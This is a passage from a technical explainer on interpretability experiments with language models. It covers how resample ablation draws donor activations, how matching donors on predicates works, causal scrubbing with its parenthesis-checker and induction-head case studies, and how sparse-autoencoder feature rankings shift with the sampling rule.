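Processing inputs in batches removes the need for a separate run for every donor in the procedure above. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, took batches of 25 inputs and rolled the activations forward along the batch, so that each input received the activation of another. One ordinary run of the batch gives the original losses and all the donor activations, and one altered run gives the new losses. Repeating the altered run with every shift from 1 to 24 covers all 600 ordered pairs of different inputs.

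The batch has to be in random order. If neighbouring entries are passages from the same document, shifting the batch by one place gives each recipient a donor on the same subject, and the sampling is no longer marginal. In one study of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, resampling separated the different kinds of head most clearly, but by so little that the study used mean ablation by default.

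### Recipients, donors and the standard error

A single donor can give a misleading result. McGrath and colleagues used 15 donor prompts and measured how much the ablated layer itself still added to the score of the model's preferred next token. This contribution averaged close to zero across donors, as it should if the swap removes the layer's information. But it varied a great deal from donor to donor, so McGrath and colleagues advise using a reasonably large sample.

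How large depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose the experimenter uses the same $m$ donors for all $n$ recipients. The rise in loss varies for three reasons: some recipients are more sensitive than others (variance $\sigma_R^2$), some donors do more harm than others ($\sigma_D^2$), and some pairings are unusually good or bad ($\sigma_I^2$). The standard error of the overall average is then

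$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{nm}}$$

Adding recipients does nothing to the middle term. If each recipient has its own $K$ independently drawn donors instead, the donor variation averages out over all the pairs:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2}{nK}}$$

Take $\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_D^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_I^2 = 2$, and suppose there is enough computing power for 15,000 altered runs.

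| Design | Recipients | Donors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared donors | 1,000 | the same 15 for all | 0.26 |
| Fresh donors | 1,000 | 15 each | 0.035 |
| Fresh donors | 15,000 | 1 each | 0.016 |

Sharing donors makes the estimate more than seven times as uncertain here. The increase is easy to overlook because treating the 15,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.016 in all three cases. A safer method for the shared design is to average the results by recipient and by donor, then add the variance of the recipient averages divided by $n$ to the variance of the donor averages divided by $m$. The sum is a squared standard error that is only slightly too large.

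For an average over a dataset, adding recipients is usually a better use of computing power than adding donors per recipient. For a claim about one particular input, only more donors can reduce the noise. Reporting a standard error for such averages fits with what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more broadly, that interpretability methods are statistical estimators whose uncertainty researchers should quantify.

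Redrawing donors also helps when the results guide a search for a circuit. A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that someone who sets many nodes to zero or to their means can get almost any result by choosing nodes whose errors cancel, and suggests making the ablations random. A donor fixed at the start of the search would be just as easy to exploit as a mean.

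### Three different averages

Write $f(x, y)$ for the loss on recipient $x$ when the component has the value $y$, and $Y = A(X')$ for the activation of a random donor. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- the loss at the average activation, $f(x, \mathbb{E}[Y])$, which is what mean ablation measures;
- the average loss over donors, $\mathbb{E}[f(x, Y)]$, which is what marginal resampling estimates;
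- the loss of the averaged output, $\ell(\mathbb{E}[M_A(x, Y)])$, where the experimenter averages the model's predictions over donors before scoring them.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish the first two in their appendix: mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. The third arises when someone averages the output probabilities over donors before computing the loss.

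A small example shows how much they can differ. A component has the value 1 on three quarters of the reference set and −1 on the rest. For one recipient, its value is 1 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Replacing the value with −1 lowers that probability to 0.01. Between these two values, the log-odds of the right answer change linearly with the component's value. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, so the original loss is about 0.01.

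The average activation is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.91 and a loss of 0.10. The average loss over donors is $0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 4.61 \approx 1.16$, nearly all of it from the donors with −1. The average probability is 0.745, which gives a loss of 0.29. An experimenter could therefore call the same component nearly irrelevant or very important, depending on whether they average the activations, the probabilities or the losses.

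The usual losses, such as cross-entropy and squared error, are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged output cannot exceed the average loss. The loss under mean ablation can fall below, between or above these two. If the output is linear in the component's value, mean ablation gives exactly the averaged output, and if the score is also linear, as a logit difference is, all three quantities are equal. Later layers are generally far from linear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute for the real activation.

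This bears on an exchange under Miller and colleagues' post about their paper. A commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. A co-author replied that the two take the same compute, and that resampling biases the model toward a particular corrupt output. The commenter turned out to mean an average over all donors. In the notation above, the commenter regarded both $f(x, \mathbb{E}[Y])$ and $f(x, y)$ for a single donor as ways to approximate $\mathbb{E}[f(x, Y)]$ with less compute.

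A single donor gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average loss, and the estimate improves as the experimenter adds draws. With mean ablation, computing the mean over more inputs makes the result more precise but brings it closer to $f(x, \mathbb{E}[Y])$, which may be far from the average loss.

Replacing an activation with the mean of a few donors falls between resampling and mean ablation. With $k$ independent donors, the expected squared displacement is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/k)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activation. This equals $2\sigma^2$ for resampling, where $k = 1$, and approaches the $\sigma^2$ of mean ablation as $k$ grows. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score rose with the number of prompts behind each mean, and that they needed only about four prompts to reproduce the published figure of 87%. They suspect that a mean over so few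 prompts still pushes the model toward particular wrong answers, whereas a mean over many only destroys information. A description of a mean ablation experiment is therefore incomplete without the number of inputs behind the mean.

Ratio scores involve another choice of the same kind. The 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller and colleagues think it more natural to compute the ratio for each prompt and then average, which gives a substantially different result. Some prompts then score above 10,000%, and few come close to 100%. A ratio can be very large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dividing the averages avoids that problem, but the full model's average can itself be close to zero. In their counterexample, the full model's difference is 1 on about half the prompts and −1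 on the others, so a circuit that always gives 1 gets an enormous score. Publishing the unnormalised differences for each prompt lets readers check for both problems.

### When to sample marginally

Marginal sampling is the right choice when the claim is that the component doesn't matter at all on the reference set. A near-zero gap is then fairly strong support, especially if the loss compares the altered output with the original one, because increases and decreases in loss then can't cancel. At least one constant replacement must do no worse than donors do on average, so Li and Janson's optimal ablation would find a gap at least as small. A small gap under optimal ablation doesn't imply a small one under marginal sampling, since a harmless constant may exist even when random donors raise the loss a lot.

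"Doesn't matter" here means that the model's output doesn't change. The component may still do something in an ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues found that when they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. Their model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain the backup behaviour that researchers had seen earlier in GPT-2 small.

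Marginal sampling is the wrong choice if the claim allows the component to carry some information. For example, if the claim is that a head conveys only whether the subject is singular or plural, many random donors will have the wrong grammatical number, so the loss can rise even though the claim is true.

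## Drawing donors that match the input

Matched sampling draws the donor only from inputs that agree with the recipient on a stated predicate, so that $\phi(X') = \phi(X)$. The experimenter computes the predicate for every input in the reference set, sorts the inputs into classes by its value, and draws each recipient's donor from the same class. The rest of the procedure is the same as for marginal sampling.

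Matching reduces how far the swap moves the activation, because the donor and the input belong to the same class and only variation within that class contributes. The expected squared displacement falls from $2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$ to $2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid \phi)]$.

### Two uses of a match

The experimenter can match donors to the recipient on the property the component is supposed to carry, or on everything except that property. In the earlier example, the claim is that a head contributes only the number of the subject, and the recipient is "The keys to the cabinet".

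"The dogs in the yard" is a donor matched on number. If the model predicts the verb as well as before with head outputs from such donors, nothing in the head's output besides number matters on this reference set.

The donor "The key to the cabinet" would match the input on everything except number. If the model switches from "are" to "is", information about number passes through the head.

The claim predicts no change in the first test and a large change in the second. Both tests are necessary because a head that the model ignores would pass the first, and a head that carries the number along with other information the model needs would pass the second.

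| | Other properties vary | Other properties fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed property varies** | marginal sampling | counterfactual pair |
| **Claimed property fixed** | match on the claimed property | exact match, which tests nothing |

The sizes of these gaps are not directly comparable. Suppose the component adds $at + br$ to the model's output, where $t$ is the number and $r$ is an unrelated property, both independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and suppose we measure damage by the squared change in output. A random donor gives $2a^2 + 2b^2$ on average, a donor matched on $t$ gives $2b^2$, and a pair that flips $t$ but keeps $r$ fixed gives $4a^2$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, these are 20, 2 and 36. The pair does more damage than the random donor because half of all random donors have the same number as the input.

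### Causal scrubbing: matching at every node

A hypothesis about a whole computation includes a claim about each part, so each part needs its own predicate. Causal scrubbing applies the first kind of match to all the parts at once, working backwards from the output.

Chan and colleagues explain it with a small example. Each input has three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and a correct answer, True or False. The model has four components: A, B and C feed into D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A computes whether $z_1 > 3$, B computes whether $z_2 > 3$, D answers True if either condition holds, and C doesn't matter. One run of the algorithm might go as follows:

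1. Draw a recipient, say (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is True. Keep only the answer.
2. Draw a donor for D that agrees with the recipient on whether either condition holds, say (8, 0, 4).
3. Draw a donor for A that agrees with D's donor on whether $z_1 > 3$, say (4, 1, 2). Draw a donor for B that agrees with D's donor on whether $z_2 > 3$, say (1, 2, 9). Draw any input at all for C.
4. A is supposed to use only $z_1$, so take the $z_2$ and $z_3$ that it receives from another random input. Do the same for the numbers B is supposed to ignore.
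5. Compute A, B and C on these inputs, pass the results to D, and compare D's answer with the recipient's correct answer.

Both conditions held for the recipient, but only A's condition holds in the scrubbed run. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs True. Every activation in the scrubbed run comes from an input other than the recipient. The experimenter repeats this for many recipients and compares the average loss with the model's ordinary loss.

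The scrubbed model would be a poor test if D received combinations of conditions that never occur together, or that occur much more often than usual. Lemma 1 in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* rules this out. It rests on a simple fact about matched donors. The probability of drawing a particular donor $x'$ is the probability that the recipient falls in the same class as $x'$, times the probability of drawing $x'$ from that class:

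$$P(X' = x') = P(\phi(X) = \phi(x')) \times \frac{P(x')}{P(\phi(X) = \phi(x'))} = P(x')$$

So if recipients follow the reference distribution, their matched donors do too. D's donor therefore follows it, and so do A's and B's donors, which the algorithm matches to D's. Because A's and B's donors agree with D's donor on their respective conditions, D receives the pair of conditions that holds for D's donor. Over many runs, D receives each pair as often as it would normally.

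The order of the draws is essential. Suppose each condition holds on half the inputs, independently of the other. If the experimenter skipped D's donor and matched A's and B's donors separately to the recipient on "either condition holds", each donor would fail its own condition a third of the time when the recipient's answer was True. Both donors would fail in a ninth of the cases where that answer was True, and D would wrongly output False. A true hypothesis would therefore fail on one in 12 of all inputs.

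The lemma covers the properties named in the hypothesis, not everything in the activations. If A and B both carried information about $z_3$ as well, they would agree about it in an ordinary run but could conflict in a scrubbed one. The appendix also proves that, among all the distributions of inputs that satisfy the lemma, the algorithm samples from the one with the highest entropy. In other words, it preserves no correlation that the hypothesis doesn't require. (Inputs that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant share a donor if they feed the same component, a choice that can affect the result.)

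### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues tried the algorithm on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model is right on 99.99% of random strings. A balanced string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones (the count test), and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones at any point when the string is read from right to left (the horizon test).

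Earlier work on the model had suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the count test and head 2.1 outputs the result of the horizon test. So the experimenters drew donors for heads 1.0 and 2.0 that had the same count test result as the recipient, and a donor for head 2.1 that had the same horizon test result. Everything else that feeds the output came from a random string. This recovered 88% of the loss, measured against shuffled labels.

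The original predicate for heads 1.0 and 2.0 was slightly wrong because it didn't check how the string starts. A string such as ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but it can't be balanced because it starts with a closing one, and head 2.0's activation carries this information. Under the original predicate, a balanced recipient could receive that activation and with it a signal that the string was unbalanced. Also requiring the string to start with an opening parenthesis raised the loss recovered to 93% and reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65.

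| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, with the refined count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Refined test, plus a source for the information in heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Refined test, plus a separate donor for each position that head 2.1 reads | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
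| Same, with an adjusted horizon test | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The researchers point out that they could not have known from the 88% alone that the predicate needed work. The two versions of the count test agree on most strings, so most donors drawn with the wrong predicate were also acceptable under the right one. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a predicate is exactly right, especially if other plausible predicates are strongly correlated with it on the reference set.

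More detailed hypotheses scored lower. In one, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the result of the count test from head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis. Drawing head 0.0's donors to match the input on that test recovered 88%, compared with 84% when they were drawn at random. The difference is small but larger than the sampling noise.

Head 0.0 seems to encode, along a single direction, the proportion $p$ of opening parentheses from its position to the end of the string. To test this, the experimenters wrote the head's output as $g(p)$, the value predicted from $p$, plus a remainder. They then took $g(p)$ from a matched string and the remainder from a random one. The loss recovered stayed at 88%, so the remainder seems to contribute little.

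The hardest test was of head 2.1, which combines the results of horizon tests at every position. Each position had its own donor, matched on the horizon test at that position. A string can have up to 40 donors, and a single misleading one is enough to make the head signal "unbalanced". If 2% of permitted donors were misleading, 55% of the longest strings would receive at least one. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, and the hypothesis recovered only 77% overall.

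Again, a better predicate helped. The original horizon test assumed that head 0.0 attends evenly to its own position and all later ones, but the head also attends a little to earlier positions. Adjusting the test for this raised the figure to 84%. When the researchers combined the detailed accounts of the two tests, the loss was 1.22, close to the sum of the separate losses, 0.53 and 0.68.

### Induction heads

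The second experiment used a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLPs. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", the head attends to "ley", the token that followed "urs" the first time, and predicts that it comes next.

Chan and colleagues tested two such heads on tokens after which this strategy tends to help. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They reported the percentage of this 0.053 gap that each hypothesis recovered. Because the baseline is a model without working induction heads, these percentages are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

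An explanation of a head has to cover its queries, keys and values. The query at the current position is compared with the keys at earlier positions to determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. In the standard account, queries and values come directly from the tokens, and keys come from a first-layer head that copies each token's predecessor. Tested separately, the claims about queries, keys and values restored 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap, but tested together they restored only 35%.

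The researchers then added more of the first layer to the hypothesis:

| Information the induction heads are allowed to use | Gap restored |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also the first-layer heads' processing of the current and previous token, with attention patterns from another text | 62% |
| Also the token before those, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the true outputs of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
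| As in the 76% version, but with queries computed as if those three heads attended only to the current token | 86% |

The version that restored 91% did so partly because it left four heads untouched, which makes it a weaker claim. The 86% version is more informative because it is more specific and scores almost as well.

For these hypotheses, the experimenters either computed a path from the real text or took it from one randomly chosen other text. They matched donors on a predicate only in a final refinement. The previous-token head usually attends to the previous token, but behaves differently after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks, and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. So they labelled each position typical or atypical and took the head's attention pattern from a text with the same label at that position. This raised the share of the gap restored from 86% to 89%.

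The researchers acknowledge that the predicate is crude. After "a" the head attends two tokens back, while at a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself more than usual. Both positions still count as atypical, so they can exchange patterns. The improvement therefore shows that the distinction captures something the model uses, but not that typicality is all that matters.

### Counterfactual pairs

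The second use of matching needs a donor that differs from the recipient only in the property under study. Few reference sets contain such a donor for every recipient, so experimenters usually create one by editing the recipient. Li and Janson write the edit as a function $\pi$, so the altered model computes $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$.

For IOI, the usual edit replaces the names with random distinct ones. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might become "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The template, the place and the object stay the same, but no name occurs twice, so the donor has no right answer. This edit changes both which names appear and whether one is repeated, so if swapping a head's activation hurts the model's performance, the head may carry either kind of information.

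In the greater-than task, the correct endings for "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" are 90 to 99. In the donor prompt, the conflict begins in 1801 instead. A component that carried "89" then supplies "01", which rules out almost no endings.

Such donors are often atypical of the reference set. The edited IOI sentence is no longer an IOI sentence, and every greater-than donor has the same final digits. Lemma 1 therefore doesn't apply to them, and a component may receive a mix of values quite different from its usual one.

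Matched donors can also carry information about the recipient, which is why Li and Janson count this as only a partial ablation. In the greater-than example, the donor still mentions a conflict in the 1800s. If a head carries the word "conflict" and the model uses it to guess how long the event lasted, the swap leaves that information in place. The loss gap then understates how much the head contributes.

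Matching on a predicate is partial too, but it leaks less. The donor depends on the recipient only through the predicate, so its activation can reveal at most the predicate's value. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(X; A(X')) \le H(\phi(X))$$

which is at most one bit for a two-valued predicate. A counterfactual pair can reveal everything the edit left alone. Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. For a test of whether the year passes through a head, holding the rest fixed is the purpose of the design. It becomes a fault when someone reads the gap as the head's total importance.

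The shared words also help because they make the donor's activation conflict less with the rest of the recipient's state. Li and Janson think this is the main reason the method is popular, and that the method is perhaps the best of the earlier ways to measure the effect of lost information. On IOI, the importance rankings from paired donors and from their own optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the gap under paired donors, even though a constant carries no information about the recipient. Some of the damage from paired donors must therefore come from misleading information (spoofing), which the edit reduces but doesn't remove.

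The main limitation is that someone has to write the edit, which should remove the property while leaving nearly every token in the same place. This is easy for a template with slots for names or years, but may be impossible for open-ended text. Making a sarcastic review sincere, for example, would change words throughout, altering its length, vocabulary and tone. If the behaviour under study is predicting ordinary web text, there may be no single property to edit. Li and Janson add that each new task needs its own edit, and that designing one is subjective.

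Matching on a predicate requires much less for such text, because the experimenter needs a way to label existing inputs, such as a program or a classifier, but doesn't need to rewrite them.

### From no matching to exact matching

Marginal sampling doesn't require the donor to match the recipient on any property. Each property added to the predicate divides the reference set into smaller classes and makes the donor more like the recipient. If the predicate identifies the input completely, the donor is the recipient itself or a duplicate. The loss gap is then zero for every component in every model, so the test can't refute any claim.

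Between these extremes, a stricter match makes a small gap less convincing, because fewer swaps could have revealed a mistake, but it can make a large gap more informative. If donors that match the recipient on number, tense and topic still hurt performance, the head must carry information beyond those three properties, or the donor activation must fit badly with the rest of the recipient's state.

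Small classes cause trouble well before the match is exact. Suppose $N$ inputs fall into $C$ classes and the experimenter draws donors uniformly, with the recipient included. In a class of $n_c$ inputs, the recipient is its own donor with probability $1/n_c$. Over the whole reference set, the fraction of swaps that change nothing is

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{n_c} = \frac{C}{N}$$

When a donor is drawn at random from all the inputs that match the original, the original itself can be drawn, and the swap then does nothing. The expected share of such swaps is the number of classes divided by the number of inputs. With 2,000 inputs and one two-valued property, there are two classes, so the share is 0.1%. Ten such properties can produce 1,024 classes, and if all of them occur, the share is 51%.

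Excluding the recipient solves the problem for classes with at least two members, though in a class of two each recipient always gets the other member as its donor. An input alone in its class has no donor. The experimenter can drop it, which shifts the test towards common kinds of input, or draw its donor from a broader class, which weakens the match for unusual inputs. Either choice can affect the result, so a report should include the class sizes and the number of recipients the experimenter dropped or matched more loosely.

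Adding properties can also test a hypothesis that has already passed. Chan and colleagues propose an adversarial version where an opponent adds restrictions, leaving only the swaps that satisfy both the hypothesis's predicates and the opponent's. If this changes the loss considerably, the original hypothesis left something out.

This would catch the false hypothesis about hashes described earlier, which gained extra points because matching on the right answer let easy questions supply guesses for hard ones. Those points disappear once donors must also agree on whether the question is easy or hard. The researchers have not solved the case where the opponent wants to divide the computation in a way that is incompatible with the original division.

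### Matching sparse autoencoder features

The choice of predicate can reverse a study's conclusion. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides an example, using features from sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0$$

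Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active on the current token. Most of the $z_j$ are zero. Ideally, each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The study's GPT-2 dictionaries each had 3,072 features, at most 64 of which could be active on any token. They were trained on the residual stream in the middle of the model.

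Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gives a partly different dictionary. In the study, a feature counts as shared if the other dictionary has a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 46.6% of features are shared. The question is whether the most important features are shared more or less often than that.

The answer depends on how one measures importance. The study resampled each feature's activation 16 times, using values from separate articles, and ranked the features by the resulting rise in loss. It compared three rules:

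- **Marginal:** replace every value with a random one for that feature, including zeros.
- **Support-preserving:** leave zeros alone, and replace positive values with other positive values for the same feature.
- **Position-stratified:** do the same, but take the new value from a similar position in the text.

The last two rules use matched sampling. The support-preserving rule matches on whether the feature is active on the token. The position-stratified rule also matches on which of eight position ranges the token falls in, the first of which contains only the first token. If a range has fewer than 32 positive values for a feature, the rule draws from all of that feature's positive values instead.

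The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important features that are shared. The baseline is the percentage shared among all the features tested.

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Support-preserving | Position-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 32.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 6.0 | 50.5 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.9 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
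| Pythia-6.9B | 69.4 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.3 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.4 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

With marginal draws, almost all of GPT-2's most important features appear to be accidents of one training run, but with either matched rule, important features in the same dictionaries appear unusually reproducible. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, however, stay below their baselines under all three rules, and the Gemma models stay above theirs. For the six largest models, the study tested only selected features, mostly ones that other measures ranked highly, so those baselines don't describe whole dictionaries.

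The likely cause is a few tokens with extremely large activations, often including the first token of a text. Because of these massive activations, about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer lies along a single direction. On the 1.4% of tokens with the largest activations, about 63 of the 64 active features point at least slightly along this direction, compared with about three on ordinary tokens. Many different combinations of features can reconstruct the same large vector, and the combination differs between training runs.

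The combinations are fragile because the features' components perpendicular to the dominant direction cancel out. Suppose two features, each at an angle $\theta$ to the dominant direction but on opposite sides of it, together reconstruct a vector of length $a$. Each has activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, so removing one leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At 80 degrees this is about $8.3a^2$, much more than the $a^2$ from removing both, but changing one feature's activation by 5% gives an error of only about $0.02a^2$.

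This would explain why the rules disagree. If a feature is strongly active on the first token of every 100-token text and inactive elsewhere, a marginal draw replaces its first-token value with zero 99% of the time, which breaks the cancellation. It also inserts a large value into about one ordinary token per text. A support-preserving draw replaces one large value with another, which changes almost nothing if the feature's strength on first tokens is similar across texts. The feature then drops out of the top 50, and more ordinary features take its place.

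Other results in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* fit this account. When the study ranked GPT-2's features by setting them to zero, 5.5% of the top 50 were shared. Leaving the first token out of the loss raised this to 70% without retraining. In Llama, excluding the first position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and support-preserving draws produce the largest reversal of any model. In Qwen, the share stays at 99.7% with that position excluded, and adding position to the match makes no difference. When the study trained new autoencoders with the dominant direction removed from their input, at least 76.5% of the top features were shared in every model under every rule.

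Both matched and marginal rules can give misleading measures of importance. A support-preserving draw tests whether the feature's exact strength matters once it is active. The "is Python" feature described earlier would have a gap of zero under this rule, because all its positive values are the same. The marginal rule would detect that feature, but it also gives high scores to features whose removal merely upsets a cancellation.

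A test with counterfactual pairs helps separate the two. The study selected five features from the top 50 and replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. The edit counted as a success if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and the model did not switch when the donor differed only in a noun that wasn't the subject. With features from the original zero-ablation ranking, the success rate was 0% in both GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. Excluding features that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction before taking the top 50 raised the rate to 9.0% in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already reproducible, the rate was about 65% with or without the exclusion.

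## How a donor pushes the model toward another answer

Swapping in a donor's activation removes what the component had computed about the recipient and supplies information about the donor instead. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Both contribute to the loss gap, but Li and Janson argue that spoofing accounts for most of it on the tasks researchers usually study.

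### Deletion and two forms of spoofing

Head 9.9's output in the sentence about Mary and John favours "Mary". When the experimenter discards that output, the later layers no longer receive its contribution towards the right name. Any replacement that is independent of the recipient causes this deletion.

Spoofing takes two forms. In the first, the replacement makes the model process $x$ as if it were a different input $x'$. For example, the head's activation from the sentence about Anna and Tom favours "Anna", so some probability moves to a name that doesn't occur in the recipient. In the second, the replacement contradicts information about $x$ that other components still carry. The model wasn't trained on that combination, so later activations can become incoherent.

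Li and Janson use a small example to distinguish deletion from the first form of spoofing. A classifier has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and two labels. It relies entirely on component $A$ to tell the inputs apart, and it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the information from $A$ disappeared, we would expect the model to give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ (the paper omits the minus sign). If the model instead receives $A(x')$ while running on $x$, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the model lacks the same single bit of information in both cases.

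The swapped run in this example is on-distribution, because the model depends only on $A$ and the run therefore looks like an ordinary run on $x'$. Li and Janson therefore consider their distinction more precise than the usual complaint that ablation takes a model off-distribution. Spoofing can happen in a normal state, and an abnormal state can also be harmless if later components respond to the replacement as they would to the original. They add that the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so almost any change to one of them produces a combination with close to zero probability.

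Experiments on larger models show the first form clearly. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts label a series of sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", then ask for the label of a new sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt lowered the margin in Qwen3-4B by 7.18 nats (natural-log units). Gao and Gao then ran the original prompt but replaced the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 with those from the swapped prompt. This replacement alone lowered the margin by about 6.2 nats, 86% of the drop from swapping the labels.

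If the model treats the two labels alike, its margin was about 3.6 nats before the exchange and −3.6 after it. Losing all information about which label goes with which kind of sentence would lower the margin by 3.6 nats, to zero. The swap lowered it by well over that, so the model gave the donor's answer a higher probability rather than just becoming unsure.

Gao and Gao wanted the donor to push the model toward another answer because they were tracing how the label reaches the output. In a resample ablation with random donors, this push is a side effect. When two labels are equally common, about half of random donors have the other label as their answer.

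They also ran a control in which they replaced one of the example sentences with another of the same label, class and length. No activation they transferred from that prompt moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats. In this task, then, a change of wording has almost no effect on the margin unless it changes what the donor implies about the answer.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a probable case of the second form. Many features in the study share one dominant direction, and their remaining parts cancel out. For each of the 50 most important features, the experimenters removed only the part outside the dominant direction. Across four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the resulting imbalance, which the model doesn't normally encounter, rather than from losing the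 dominant signal.

### A model with two bits

In a toy model, deletion and both forms of spoofing combine in a single average. Each input is a pair of bits, $s$ and $t$. The four pairs are equally likely, and each has its own correct output token. Component $A$ carries both bits, while the rest of the model carries only $s$.

If the two values of $s$ agree, the model assigns probability 0.97 to the token for $s$ and $A$'s $t$, and 0.01 to each of the other three. If they disagree, it assigns 0.25 to every token. The two values always agree in an ordinary run, so the loss is $-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$ nats.

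The next table gives the loss for every recipient and donor, written as $st$.

| Recipient | Donor 00 | Donor 01 | Donor 10 | Donor 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 0.03 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| **01** | 4.61 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| **10** | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 4.61 |
| **11** | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.61 | 0.03 |

Each sampling rule averages over a different part of this table:

| How the experimenter draws the donor | Average loss |
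|---|---|
| No swap | 0.03 |
| Marginal | 1.85 |
| Matched on $s$ | 2.32 |
| Matched on $t$ | 0.71 |
| Matched on $s$, outputs averaged before scoring | 0.71 |

Someone who knew $s$ but had no information about $t$ could do no better than split the probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Deleting the information about $t$ must therefore raise the loss by about 0.66 nats over the intact loss, and any further increase is due to spoofing.

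A quarter of marginal donors are identical to the recipient and leave the loss unchanged. Another quarter have the same $s$ but the other $t$. These cause the first form of spoofing, in which the model gives a wrong answer high probability, and the loss is 4.61. The remaining half have a different $s$ and cause the second form, in which the model spreads its probability evenly, and the loss is 1.39. Average loss rises by 1.82, nearly three times the increase from deletion.

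**Matching on $s$.** If each bit is a coordinate with the value 0 or 1, matching on $s$ halves the expected squared displacement between donor and recipient, from 1 to 0.5. The loss still goes up, because matching excludes all the donors that disagree on $s$. Those donors do less damage than average because the conflict keeps the model from being confident. Of the remaining donors, half are harmless and half give a loss of 4.61.

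Matching raises the average loss whenever matching donors do more damage than the excluded ones. Whether they do depends on how the model resolves conflicts between $A$ and the rest of the model. If it followed $A$ on both bits regardless of what the rest of the model carried, marginal donors would give a loss of 3.46, and matching on $s$ would lower it to 2.32. So an experimenter can't judge a predicate by whether matching on it does less damage than marginal sampling. Comparing the matched loss with the intact loss tests the null hypothesis.

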